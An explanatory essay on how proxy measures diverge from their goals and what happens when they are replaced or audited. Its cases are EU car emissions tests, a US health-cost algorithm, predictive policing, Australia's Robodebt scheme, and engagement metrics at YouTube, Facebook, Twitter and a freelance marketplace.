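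The ICCT published its first report on the gap in 2012, but the EU did not begin to replace the NEDC with a much more realistic test, the WLTP, until September 2017. For cars registered in 2018, the average gap was 30 per cent against the NEDC figure and about 8 per cent against the WLTP figure, so the replacement removed nearly three-quarters of it.

The gap then grew again. By 2023 it had reached about 12 per cent in the drivers' records, growing by roughly 0.8 percentage points a year, compared with an average of 2.2 under the NEDC. It seems to have levelled off in 2024. The WLTP has so far lost accuracy more slowly than the NEDC, which is encouraging evidence for replacing a test, although manufacturers have had only a few years to adapt to the new one.

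### A monitor written into the law

A 2019 regulation also requires the European Commission to use data from on-board fuel meters to ensure that the laboratory figures stay representative, according to the European Environment Agency. The meters, which new cars have had to carry since 2021, record all the fuel a car burns and the distance it travels over its lifetime. Garages read them during repairs, and since 2023 official inspectors have read them too, if the owner agrees.

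When the ICCT published an earlier report based on drivers' records, the carmakers' trade association, ACEA, objected that the records were "not fully representative" and that only the on-board meters were an official source, according to Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. Díaz and colleagues analysed meter readings from nearly 8 million cars and found a larger gap. Excluding plug-in hybrids, emissions exceeded the official figure by 18 per cent for cars registered in 2021 and 19 per cent for those registered in 2023. The gap is probably larger because Spritmonitor's users mostly drive their own cars, while about 60 per cent of new European cars belong to companies, whose drivers tend to burn more fuel than the official figure implies.

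The size of the gap also depends on the method. For petrol cars registered in 2021, the Commission calculated a gap of 23.7 per cent from an earlier batch of readings, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*, whereas Díaz and colleagues put it at 17.8 per cent. Changes within one series are therefore more reliable than comparisons between series.

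The same problem affects the most striking figures in the ICCT's report, which compare the fall in official emissions with the estimated fall in emissions on the road.

| New cars | Change in official emissions | Estimated change on the road |
|---|---|---|
| All, 2009–2020, old test | −26% | −12% |
| All, 2018–2023, new test | −28% | −15% |
| Excluding zero-emission cars, 2018–2023, new test | −16% | −1% |

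The last row probably overstates the capture. In it, the official emissions of cars with engines fall by a sixth, while their emissions on the road barely change. But Díaz and colleagues estimated road emissions from drivers' records for cars registered up to 2020 and mainly from on-board meters after that, and the meters give gaps 5 to 7 points higher. The switch alone probably hides an improvement of several per cent. Even allowing for that, less than half of the official improvement reached the road.

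The Commission must also assess, by the end of 2026, whether it could start correcting for a growing gap in 2030. Díaz and colleagues recommend lowering a manufacturer's target in proportion to the growth of its gap, possibly from 2027. For example, a manufacturer with a target of 90 grams whose gap grew from 18 to 22 per cent would get a new target of about 87 grams. Manufacturers would then gain little from improving only their laboratory results.

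But the meters would no longer strictly be an audit measure, because money would depend on them. Manufacturers fit the meters and have supplied all the data published so far, although they must show that the meters are accurate before a model goes on sale. Inspectors' readings and drivers' own records would become more important for checking the meters.

### How often people plug in

The gap is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that the owner can charge. For cars registered in 2021, on-board data put road emissions 265 per cent above the official figure, and for those registered in 2023, 401 per cent. The later figure covers only 16 per cent of that year's plug-in hybrids and may include too many expensive models, but nobody seriously disputes that the gap is very large.

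Most of the gap between a plug-in hybrid's official and actual emissions comes from one assumption. The official figure is an average of the car's emissions with a charged battery and with an empty one, weighted by the "utility factor", the share of distance that regulators expect drivers to cover with the battery in use. Suppose a car emits nothing on its battery and 150 grams per kilometre on its engine. If regulators assume that people drive 80 per cent of the distance on the battery, the official figure is 30 grams. If the true share is 30 per cent, the car emits 105 grams, or 250 per cent more. This gap can arise even if the laboratory measurements are perfect and the car's owner has never heard of the test.

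Regulators use a curve to convert a car's electric range into its utility factor. They can lower the factor by increasing a scaling distance in the formula, which makes each kilometre of range count for less. Öko-Institut, a German research institute, estimated how two planned increases would change the average gap.

| Rule | Scaling distance (km) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2024 | 800 | Over 300% |
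| 2025–2026 | 2,200 | About 100% |
| From 2027, as planned | 4,260 | About 40% |

A car with an electric range of 60 kilometres under the first rule would need a range of 165 kilometres to keep the same utility factor under the second. The second rule does not make owners charge their cars more often, but it does mean that manufacturers can offset fewer large petrol cars by selling hybrids that are seldom charged.

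The first increase took effect in 2025. In September 2026 The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating* reported that ACEA wanted the EU to cancel the second. Fakti's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids* reports that the Commission has instead proposed postponing it. Plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 kilometres would keep the 2025 rule until 1 January 2030, rather than moving to the stricter one on 29 November 2026. The Commission argues that the delay would give manufacturers time to invest in models with a longer range. The proposal is not yet law, and member states and the European Parliament can still object.

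The Commission concedes in its draft that there is a "significant difference" between road and laboratory emissions. The meters have therefore revealed the gap, and the delay comes from a dispute over who should bear the cost of acting on it. From 2030, the Commission would regularly update the utility factor using road data. This would be rotation guided by an audit measure, and it would begin nine years after the first cars with meters went on sale.

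## Audits and inquiries where nobody was gaming the score

The official figures for plug-in hybrids would have been wrong even if no manufacturer had exploited them, because regulators misjudged how often people charge their cars. An American health care algorithm and an Australian debt-recovery scheme also relied on proxies that were wrong from the start, and simulations suggest that software for directing police patrols can go wrong without anyone gaming it. Replacing a measure does not help if the new one has the same fault.

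### Medical costs as a stand-in for illness

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so they use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. Unusually for outside researchers, the team could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes.

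The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3 per cent of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile. The goal was to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic conditions than White patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8.

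A count of diagnoses is an imperfect measure of illness, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also compared blood tests and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a related problem in a model for predicting strokes, which relied on signs such as a past colonoscopy because it had mostly learnt to recognise people who use a lot of health care.

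The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. Even a perfect cost forecast would therefore have ranked Black patients too low. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the measure would have passed a conventional validity check.

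To estimate the effect on who got help, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers also used the hospital's data to train three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients each algorithm scored highest.

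| What the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of these choices was defensible, and their predictions were highly correlated. An insurer that only wanted to find expensive patients would still prefer the first, but the third is clearly better for a programme meant to help the sick.

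Doctors made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2 per cent, and it would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Picking those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised it to 26.9 per cent.

Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the developer (Optum, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database). The developer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing predicted cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

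This result is good evidence that replacing a proxy can help when an audit has shown what is wrong with it. Replacing it on a fixed schedule might only have produced a newer forecast of costs. But the test used existing records, and the developer had not yet put the change into use in 2019, so the result can't show how the index would perform once hospitals relied on it.

Such an audit can be small. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to choose the least biased of the same three outcomes.

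### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Police forces have used software to forecast where crimes will happen so they can send patrols there. The software learns from recorded incidents, which depend partly on where the police have already been. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the possible effects in Oakland, California. They used a national health survey to estimate how many people in each part of the city used drugs, and compared the estimates with police records. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of it.

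Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm that the company PredPol had published. The algorithm would have sent extra patrols to Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. In a second run, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those incidents to its data. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already chosen.

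The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not involve actual predictions. The study also assumed that people commit drug crimes where they live, as HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* states. If dealing is concentrated in a few streets, the police records were less misleading than they seemed.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B. Each red ball represents an incident recorded in A, and each black ball represents one recorded in B.

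1. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching district and puts the ball back.
2. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.
3. The next day's draw uses the updated urn, which has gained nothing from the district that the officer didn't visit.

Suppose the districts have equal crime and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. In the long run, every division of patrols is equally likely, including one that sends nearly all of them to A. The early draws determine the result, and later records seem to confirm it. If instead the officer finds a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B, B's share of patrols approaches 100 per cent, although patrols in proportion to crime would give it only 52 per cent.

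Calls from the public weaken the feedback loop because they come from both districts, whichever one the officer visits. In an example based on Oakland's two districts with the most recorded incidents, the busier one should get 56.7 per cent of patrols. If only the officer's discoveries count, it eventually gets all of them. If calls and discoveries have equal weight, it gets about 60 per cent under Ensign and colleagues' formula. But this assumes that people everywhere report the same share of crimes. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of Bogotá, which found that models predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom went to the police.

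Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some of the officer's discoveries, with a larger share discarded in districts where the software was more likely to send a patrol. Suppose the officer spends 90 of 100 days in district A and 10 in district B, and finds one crime a day in either. The raw records show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the department discards 90 per cent of the records from A and 10 per cent of those from B, nine remain from each, which correctly indicates equal crime. Calls from the public stay in the data because patrols did not produce them.

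The department can make this correction without changing the software, since it only filters the input data. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected forecasts fluctuated around the right proportions. However, the correction assumes that a day's patrol finds crime at the true rate in both districts. If officers search people more readily in A, the remaining records will still overstate crime there.

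Replacing the forecasting method while keeping the same kind of records may help much less. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and found that the older practice of mapping past hotspots was also subject to feedback. The newer software was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some versions, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, so Oakland's pattern does not hold everywhere.

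Three divisions of the Los Angeles police also took part in a randomized trial between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of target areas drawn by either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between the two kinds of map. Brantingham had an interest in the result, since AMS notes that PredPol grew out of his team's research, but the random assignment makes the comparison credible.

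The trial does not contradict the simulations. Its algorithm used burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims mostly report themselves, whereas Lum and Isaac used drug crimes. The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts who may have had biases of their own. Because it switched between the two from day to day, it could not reveal a bias that builds up over years. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be justified if a system uses arrests or crimes that police have discretion to pursue. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes a later trial in Pittsburgh that used only selected crime reports and emergency calls, leaving out arrests and drug offences.

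### A year's income divided by 26

Many Australian welfare payments depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave the government only a yearly figure. From 2015, a scheme that became known as Robodebt divided the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights and demanded money from people who seemed to have been overpaid. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) says the scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

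Suppose a woman is out of work for 13 fortnights and receives a benefit of $500 in each. She then spends the other 13 fortnights of the year in a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, and stops claiming. In this invented example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200 in a fortnight. She earned nothing while claiming, so the government paid her correctly. But her income for the year averages $1,000 a fortnight, which would have entitled her to only $100. The scheme therefore calculates that she was overpaid by $400 in each of the 13 fortnights, and bills her $5,200.

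Every number in the government's records is right, and the claimant has hidden nothing. But averaging earnings is accurate only for people whose earnings are steady, and many people claim benefits because they have lost a job or work irregular hours. She might need payslips from several years earlier to clear herself.

Better evidence was available, though collecting it took work. Before Robodebt, staff generally treated a mismatch with tax records as a reason to investigate, and looked for payslips or asked employers before claiming a debt. Averaging replaced a more accurate measure, and it was appealing because it needed fewer staff.

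The government also expected large savings from the scheme. *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion article in Independent Australia, puts the promised saving at $1 billion. Savings are a poor proxy for overpayments recovered, because a false debt adds as much to the total as a real one. The people who received the bills weren't gaming anything, but the savings target gave the government a reason not to look closely at its method.

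The department had plenty of warning. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports the Royal Commission's finding that the scheme was known from its inception to be inconsistent with social security law. By the end of 2016, the scheme was under heavy public criticism. From March 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed disputed debts, issued decisions holding that averaged income did not by itself prove that somebody owed money. Each appeal was in effect a small audit, because the tribunal checked what evidence there was of a person's actual earnings. The department did not appeal these rulings, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, few other people with debts could learn of them. The department accepted that individual debts were wrong but went on calculating others in the same way.

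The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the government did not stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced all debts that relied on averaging to zero. By then it had unlawfully demanded $1.73 billion from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Outside watchdogs had not prevented this, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the inquiry also severely criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office.

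Later investigations have mostly concerned who was to blame. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six officials referred to it by the Royal Commission. The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals* reports that a separate process had by then found that seven current or former public servants had breached their obligations. The anti-corruption commission later reinvestigated, heard 39 witnesses in private and had published a 445-page report by March 2026. Independent Australia complains that the reported findings nearly exonerated two of the most senior figures. The Royal Commission had also proposed a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions, but IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* noted after the first refusal that the government had not set one up.

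### How cases come to light

These cases provide little evidence of how often proxies fail without gaming. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the error because a hospital gave them data that most outsiders never see. The Markup explains that independent studies of predictive policing are rare because the companies have not released their raw data. Australia budgeted about $30 million for its inquiry, which it held only after the scheme had harmed hundreds of thousands of people. An algorithm that misdirects help less visibly, or harms fewer people, might never be audited.

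There is slightly better evidence on how common cost was as a proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a Society of Actuaries evaluation of ten widely used health algorithms, which judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. Using cost was therefore normal in the industry, but this does not establish that all ten algorithms disadvantaged Black patients to the same extent.

Counting publicly known failures does not solve the problem either. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. These governments may make fewer mistakes, or be better at dealing with them before the public finds out.

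## Platforms: experiments, internal documents and outside audits

A company that runs an online platform can show a new version of its formula to a random sample of users and compare them with everyone else within a fortnight. Platforms therefore replace their proxies more often than governments do and measure the results better. Outsiders see only some of those results, because the companies choose what to publish, and much of what else is known comes from leaked documents.

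*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of 18 people from platforms, universities and a research institute. It distinguishes four levels at which a platform pursues a metric. The first is the ranking function, which orders posts by predictions, such as the chance that a particular user will click. The second is launch tests, which last one or two weeks and help the platform decide whether a change goes ahead. The third is holdback tests, which compare users who received a team's changes over six to twelve months with a group who did not. The fourth is company-wide goals, such as revenue or the number of daily users.

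A company can replace the proxy at one level and keep it at others. For example, if engineers add survey answers to the ranking function but managers approve only changes that increase viewing time, the surveys will affect the ranking only in ways that also increase viewing time.

### YouTube: views, watch time and satisfaction

Before 2012, YouTube's suggestions favoured videos that attracted views. A view took only a click, so uploaders could get views with a misleading title or picture. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), YouTube's Cristos Goodrow describes a tennis fan who wants Wimbledon highlights and keeps clicking on videos of people in their bedrooms talking about the match.

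In 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that kept people watching, first in its suggestions and then in search. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent, and YouTube summed up the results in search as "less clicking, more watching". In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, it argued that longer viewing was a sign of happier viewers and would also create more opportunities for revenue.

According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the company said that watch time then grew by 50 per cent a year. Cunningham and colleagues also credit the switch with a long-term rise in retention (people coming back). Higher retention would be better evidence than watch time that viewers were happier, but the Goodrow post they cite mentions only the fall in views.

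Some uploaders soon responded by making their videos shorter so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others made theirs longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither trick would necessarily work, because it was rewarding each video's contribution to a whole viewing session. Conspiracy theories may have worked better. Thomas and Uminsky cite Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, who argued that watch time rewarded them because viewers who believed that other media were lying stayed on YouTube.

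The company's own engineers also came to doubt watch time, in their case because people might regret the hours they spent. Arab News reported in 2017 that YouTube had added a measure of satisfaction that January, drawn from a survey of nearly 10 per cent of its users. One version asked whether a video from the past week was "one of the best", "one of the worst" or something in between. By 2021 the company called its measure "valued watchtime", which counts only time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars.

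Suppose 100 people watch video A for ten minutes each and 30 of them rate it highly, while another 100 watch video B for six minutes each and 80 rate it highly. Video A has more watch time (1,000 minutes against 600), but video B has more valued watch time (480 minutes against 300).

Most viewers never answer a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict what they would have said. It keeps some answers out of the training data to check the predictions. This check tests whether the model can predict survey answers, but not whether those answers reflect what people value. Such predictions can be weak. Cunningham and colleagues write that one unnamed platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in answers.

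Satisfaction is also a flawed metric because, as Goodrow conceded in 2017, people may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. YouTube therefore also pays people to judge the accuracy of videos, which neither watch time nor viewers' ratings measure, and trains software to copy their judgements. It says that when it began to demote "borderline" videos in 2019, Americans spent 70 per cent less time watching them through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to.

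A manager who relied on a two-week test of watch time would have rejected an earlier YouTube change that eventually increased it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent three weeks after YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

YouTube has mostly added proxies without retiring the old ones. According to Arab News, its chief goal in 2017 was still to maximise viewing time. In 2025 Search Engine Journal reported that clicks and watch time remained important alongside surveys. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, disputes the company's account, arguing that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. Outsiders can't settle this from the company's posts, which list the factors used in the ranking but not their weights.

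### Facebook's points for interaction

A fall in user engagement prompted Facebook to make the best-known replacement of a metric. In late 2017 people were commenting, liking and resharing less than before, according to internal documents seen by CNN's Rachel Metz. That December the company planned a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which it introduced in early 2018. MSI gave points for likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took into account how the people involved knew each other.

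Most of what outsiders know about the points Facebook gave to reactions comes from leaked documents. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Washington Post, 2021), Merrill and Oremus reported that from 2017 Facebook counted each emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", as five likes. Posts with many reactions tended to keep people on the site.

A simplified example shows how such a formula can favour posts that provoke arguments. A like is worth 1 point, a reaction 5 and a comment 15. The value for comments and all the probabilities are invented. A user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a photo of a friend's baby, a 1 per cent chance of adding a heart and a 1 per cent chance of commenting. For a political post, the chances are 5 per cent for a like, 6 per cent for an angry reaction and 4 per cent for a comment. The first row of the table shows each post's score, calculated by multiplying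 each chance by its points and adding the results. The other rows apply two changes that Facebook later made.

| Rule | Baby photo | Political post |
|---|---|---|
| All reactions worth 5 points | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Angry reactions worth nothing | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Comments on political posts also worth nothing | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Removing the points for anger is not enough in this example, because angry people also write comments. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

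A Facebook employee warned early on that giving reactions extra points could fill feeds with more controversial posts than agreeable ones and let in spam and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported an email in which BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, blamed MSI for the success of a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the company's articles about animals and self-care struggled. Peretti was not a neutral critic, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for its audience, but he was complaining about a formula that had rewarded one of his company's own posts.

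The evidence that MSI increased anger on Facebook is weaker than the headlines implied. Nieman Lab (2021) describes a 2019 report that found divisive topics doing well after the change and angry reactions dominating many publishers' pages. But it also mentions a 2017 report, from before MSI, that found highly political publishers were already good at making readers angry. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the Washington Post for focusing on anger when the extra weight applied to all five new reactions.

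The Cato Institute, an American think tank, added that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the weight mostly promoted posts that people loved. That is a fair point about the total effect, but a ranking compares individual posts, and one that made people angry still gained from the weight. Facebook later reduced the weight of "angry" to zero. If this did not affect engagement, as the blog post *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds* states, the company had gained little from promoting posts that made people angry.

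Facebook also tested whether MSI had made users better off. Leaked documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2018 comparison with users kept on the old ranking. The share of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5 per cent higher under MSI. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after six months. If half were in each group, a survey of that size would usually detect a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, so the average effect per user was probably tiny.

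However, such a test can't detect how the formula changes what publishers write, because both groups of users saw posts from the same publishers. If BuzzFeed responded to MSI by writing more articles that started arguments, people on the old ranking would have seen them too, and the comparison would have missed the harm.

The clearest gaming on Facebook relied on copying popular posts rather than provoking anger. In 2019 the company found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, were running a substantial share of the most popular pages for Christian, African American and Native American audiences. They mostly copied posts that had already done well elsewhere, because a formula that predicts engagement scores a copy about as highly as the original.

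### A private rating becomes public

YouTube and Facebook changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how quickly people learned to exploit each new proxy. An online marketplace for freelance work is a clearer case. Employers hire people for remote tasks such as programming or data entry and rate them from one to five stars. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) found in *Reputation Inflation* that the share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33 to 85 per cent between 2007 and 2016.

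Workers might simply have improved. To find out, the researchers trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the employer's written comments, then applied it to later reviews. The average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the comments at the end would have earned only 4.25 stars by the early standard. The inflated share of the rise is therefore

(4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96) ≈ 68 per cent.

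The remaining third is consistent with employers becoming more satisfied. If comments also became more generous, inflation accounts for even more of the rise. Further evidence of inflation is that employers who described the work as "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

The marketplace then tried a second, private rating, which asked employers whether they would hire the worker again. It told them that neither workers nor other employers would see the answer. About 15 per cent answered "probably not" or "definitely not", although fewer than 4 per cent of public ratings were three stars or lower. Of the employers who answered "definitely not", 28.4 per cent still gave the worker four or more stars in public.

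In June 2014 the private question changed, and employers began scoring from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the worker. Over the next nine months, these private scores fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose slightly. The private score served as an audit measure, showing a divergence that could not be seen in the public ratings alone.

In March 2015 the marketplace began to show each worker's average private score to future employers. It updated the average only after five new scores, so a worker could not tell who had given a bad one. Private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of written comments barely changed. The gap between the actual scores and those predicted from the comments grew by 0.13 points, or about 8 per cent of a standard deviation. In the researchers' preferred analysis, which compares each employer's scores before and after the change, the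 gap jumped by 0.07 points and then widened by 0.011 points a month, for a total increase of about 0.2 points after a year.

The shift is small on a ten-point scale, so it is early divergence rather than capture. It is still some of the most direct evidence of what can happen when an operator turns an audit measure into a target. Its main weakness is that the change reached every employer at once, so the written comments have to serve as the comparison. If the marketplace had also altered the rating form that month, for example, scores could have risen without any effect on comments.

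Employers could not have been afraid of retaliation from individual workers, because the scores were anonymous. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many of them did not want to damage a worker's prospects. In their model, an employer who has had bad work done gives an honest rating only if

b > c × Δw,

where b is the value the employer places on honesty, Δw is the income that the worker loses from a bad rating, and c is the share of that loss that the employer feels.

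Suppose that half of all workers are good and succeed at 80 per cent of jobs, while the other half succeed at 20 per cent, and that a successful job is worth 1. If all employers are honest, a bad rating reduces a worker's next wage by 0.36. If employers always give good ratings, a good rating gives no information, but a bad one would still show that the worker had failed and would reduce the wage by 0.18. An employer with b = 0.10 and c = 0.60 will lie in both cases. Inflation halves the harm that an honest bad rating does to the worker, but 0.60 × 0.18 is still more than 0.10.

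This explains why a new rating helped so little once it was public, since the same employers gave it and had the same reason to be kind. Filippas and colleagues expect that extra stars or more categories would help only temporarily. They mention a US Army rule that lets senior officers give the "most qualified" rating to no more than half of those they assess, but such a quota is hard to apply to an employer who hires one freelancer at a time. The marketplace could instead have kept the private score hidden and used it to check the public one. It would then have had honest ratings, but employers could not have used them when choosing whom to hire.

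Ratings also rose in the four other marketplaces the researchers examined, including one for home rentals. The researchers expect less inflation in ratings of films or products, because people don't feel guilty about rating those poorly.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Outsiders can sometimes audit a platform without its help. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) studied 806 American users of Twitter, now called X, over two weeks in February 2023. At the time, Twitter's ranking predicted whether a user would, for example, reply to a tweet, share it or linger on it. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets this ranking chose for each participant, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions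 about all the tweets, shown in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like each one.

On average, users liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they liked the ranked ones less, by 0.18 standard deviations. An operator who monitored only the overall average would have seen a small success and missed the failure on political tweets.

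The ranked tweets also contained more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Readers felt worse about the other side after reading them. These comparisons take account of whom people chose to follow, which many earlier studies did not, but past rankings may have influenced those choices. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

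The researchers then tried replacing Twitter's selection with the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 that person had rated. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

This is better for a platform that wants to give people what they ask for, but perhaps worse for a society that wants them to hear from their opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally popular tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply and the share of tweets from the reader's own side did not rise. This is promising, but the simulation had very few tweets to choose from, and the engagement ranking had selected about half of them. If Twitter really ranked by stated preferences,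 people would also adapt their tweets to the new rule.

### Surveys, quality scores and the test of retention

In a 2020 experiment, Facebook and Instagram tested an alternative to ranking by engagement: a feed that came close to showing the newest posts first. Over three months, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70 per cent on Facebook and 20 per cent on Instagram. The usual rankings penalised low-quality content as well as rewarding engagement, and the chronological feed removed both terms. An operator who abandons a flawed proxy may therefore also lose the corrections added to it over the years.

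A second Facebook experiment tested those corrections separately by giving a random group of users a ranking with fewer penalties for things such as clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. Engagement after a month was therefore a poor proxy for engagement after two years. Both results come from documents or reporting that Facebook did not choose to publish, but they fit YouTube's experience with tabloid videos.

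The workshop's participants generally agreed that many quality scores increase long-term retention. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey-based predictions correlated with retention, though Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this. Some of them work for platforms, so they have seen results that readers can't check.

Surveys of individual posts have an advantage over likes and comments because the platform chooses at random whom to ask, so publishers and their most devoted fans can't volunteer answers. But people almost always give a four or a five on a five-point scale, and the results can be very different depending on whether the question is "Do you like this post?" or "Is this post good for the world?"

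This gives the operator some freedom to choose the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. A question chosen this way may be useful for ranking posts, but its answers are not independent evidence that the existing measures are right.

Buttons for hiding or reporting posts are easier to abuse, because anyone can press them at any time. Some people report opponents' posts to get them demoted, so platforms limit how much each person's reports count. Few people use such controls, and their choices depend heavily on the default. According to a 2021 Meta document quoted in a Massachusetts court case, 0.72 per cent of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35 per cent left it on when it was already on.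 Neither figure reliably measures how many people prefer not to see likes.

Another signal is whether a post appeals to people who usually disagree. Facebook found in 2020 that comments that attracted politically varied audiences tended to be much higher quality than those popular with only one side. Twitter used a similar rule to choose which notes to attach to misleading tweets. This proxy should be harder to game than a count of likes, since a publisher can't raise it by stirring up existing supporters, but fake accounts posing as members of the other side could still raise it.

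Platforms rarely measure whether changes to their rankings improve people's lives. Even large changes usually shift measures such as well-being or political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Small average effects can conceal larger ones in particular groups, because an average change of 1 per cent might be a 10 per cent change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest. For example, a feed full of diet videos may be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder even if it is harmless to most people.

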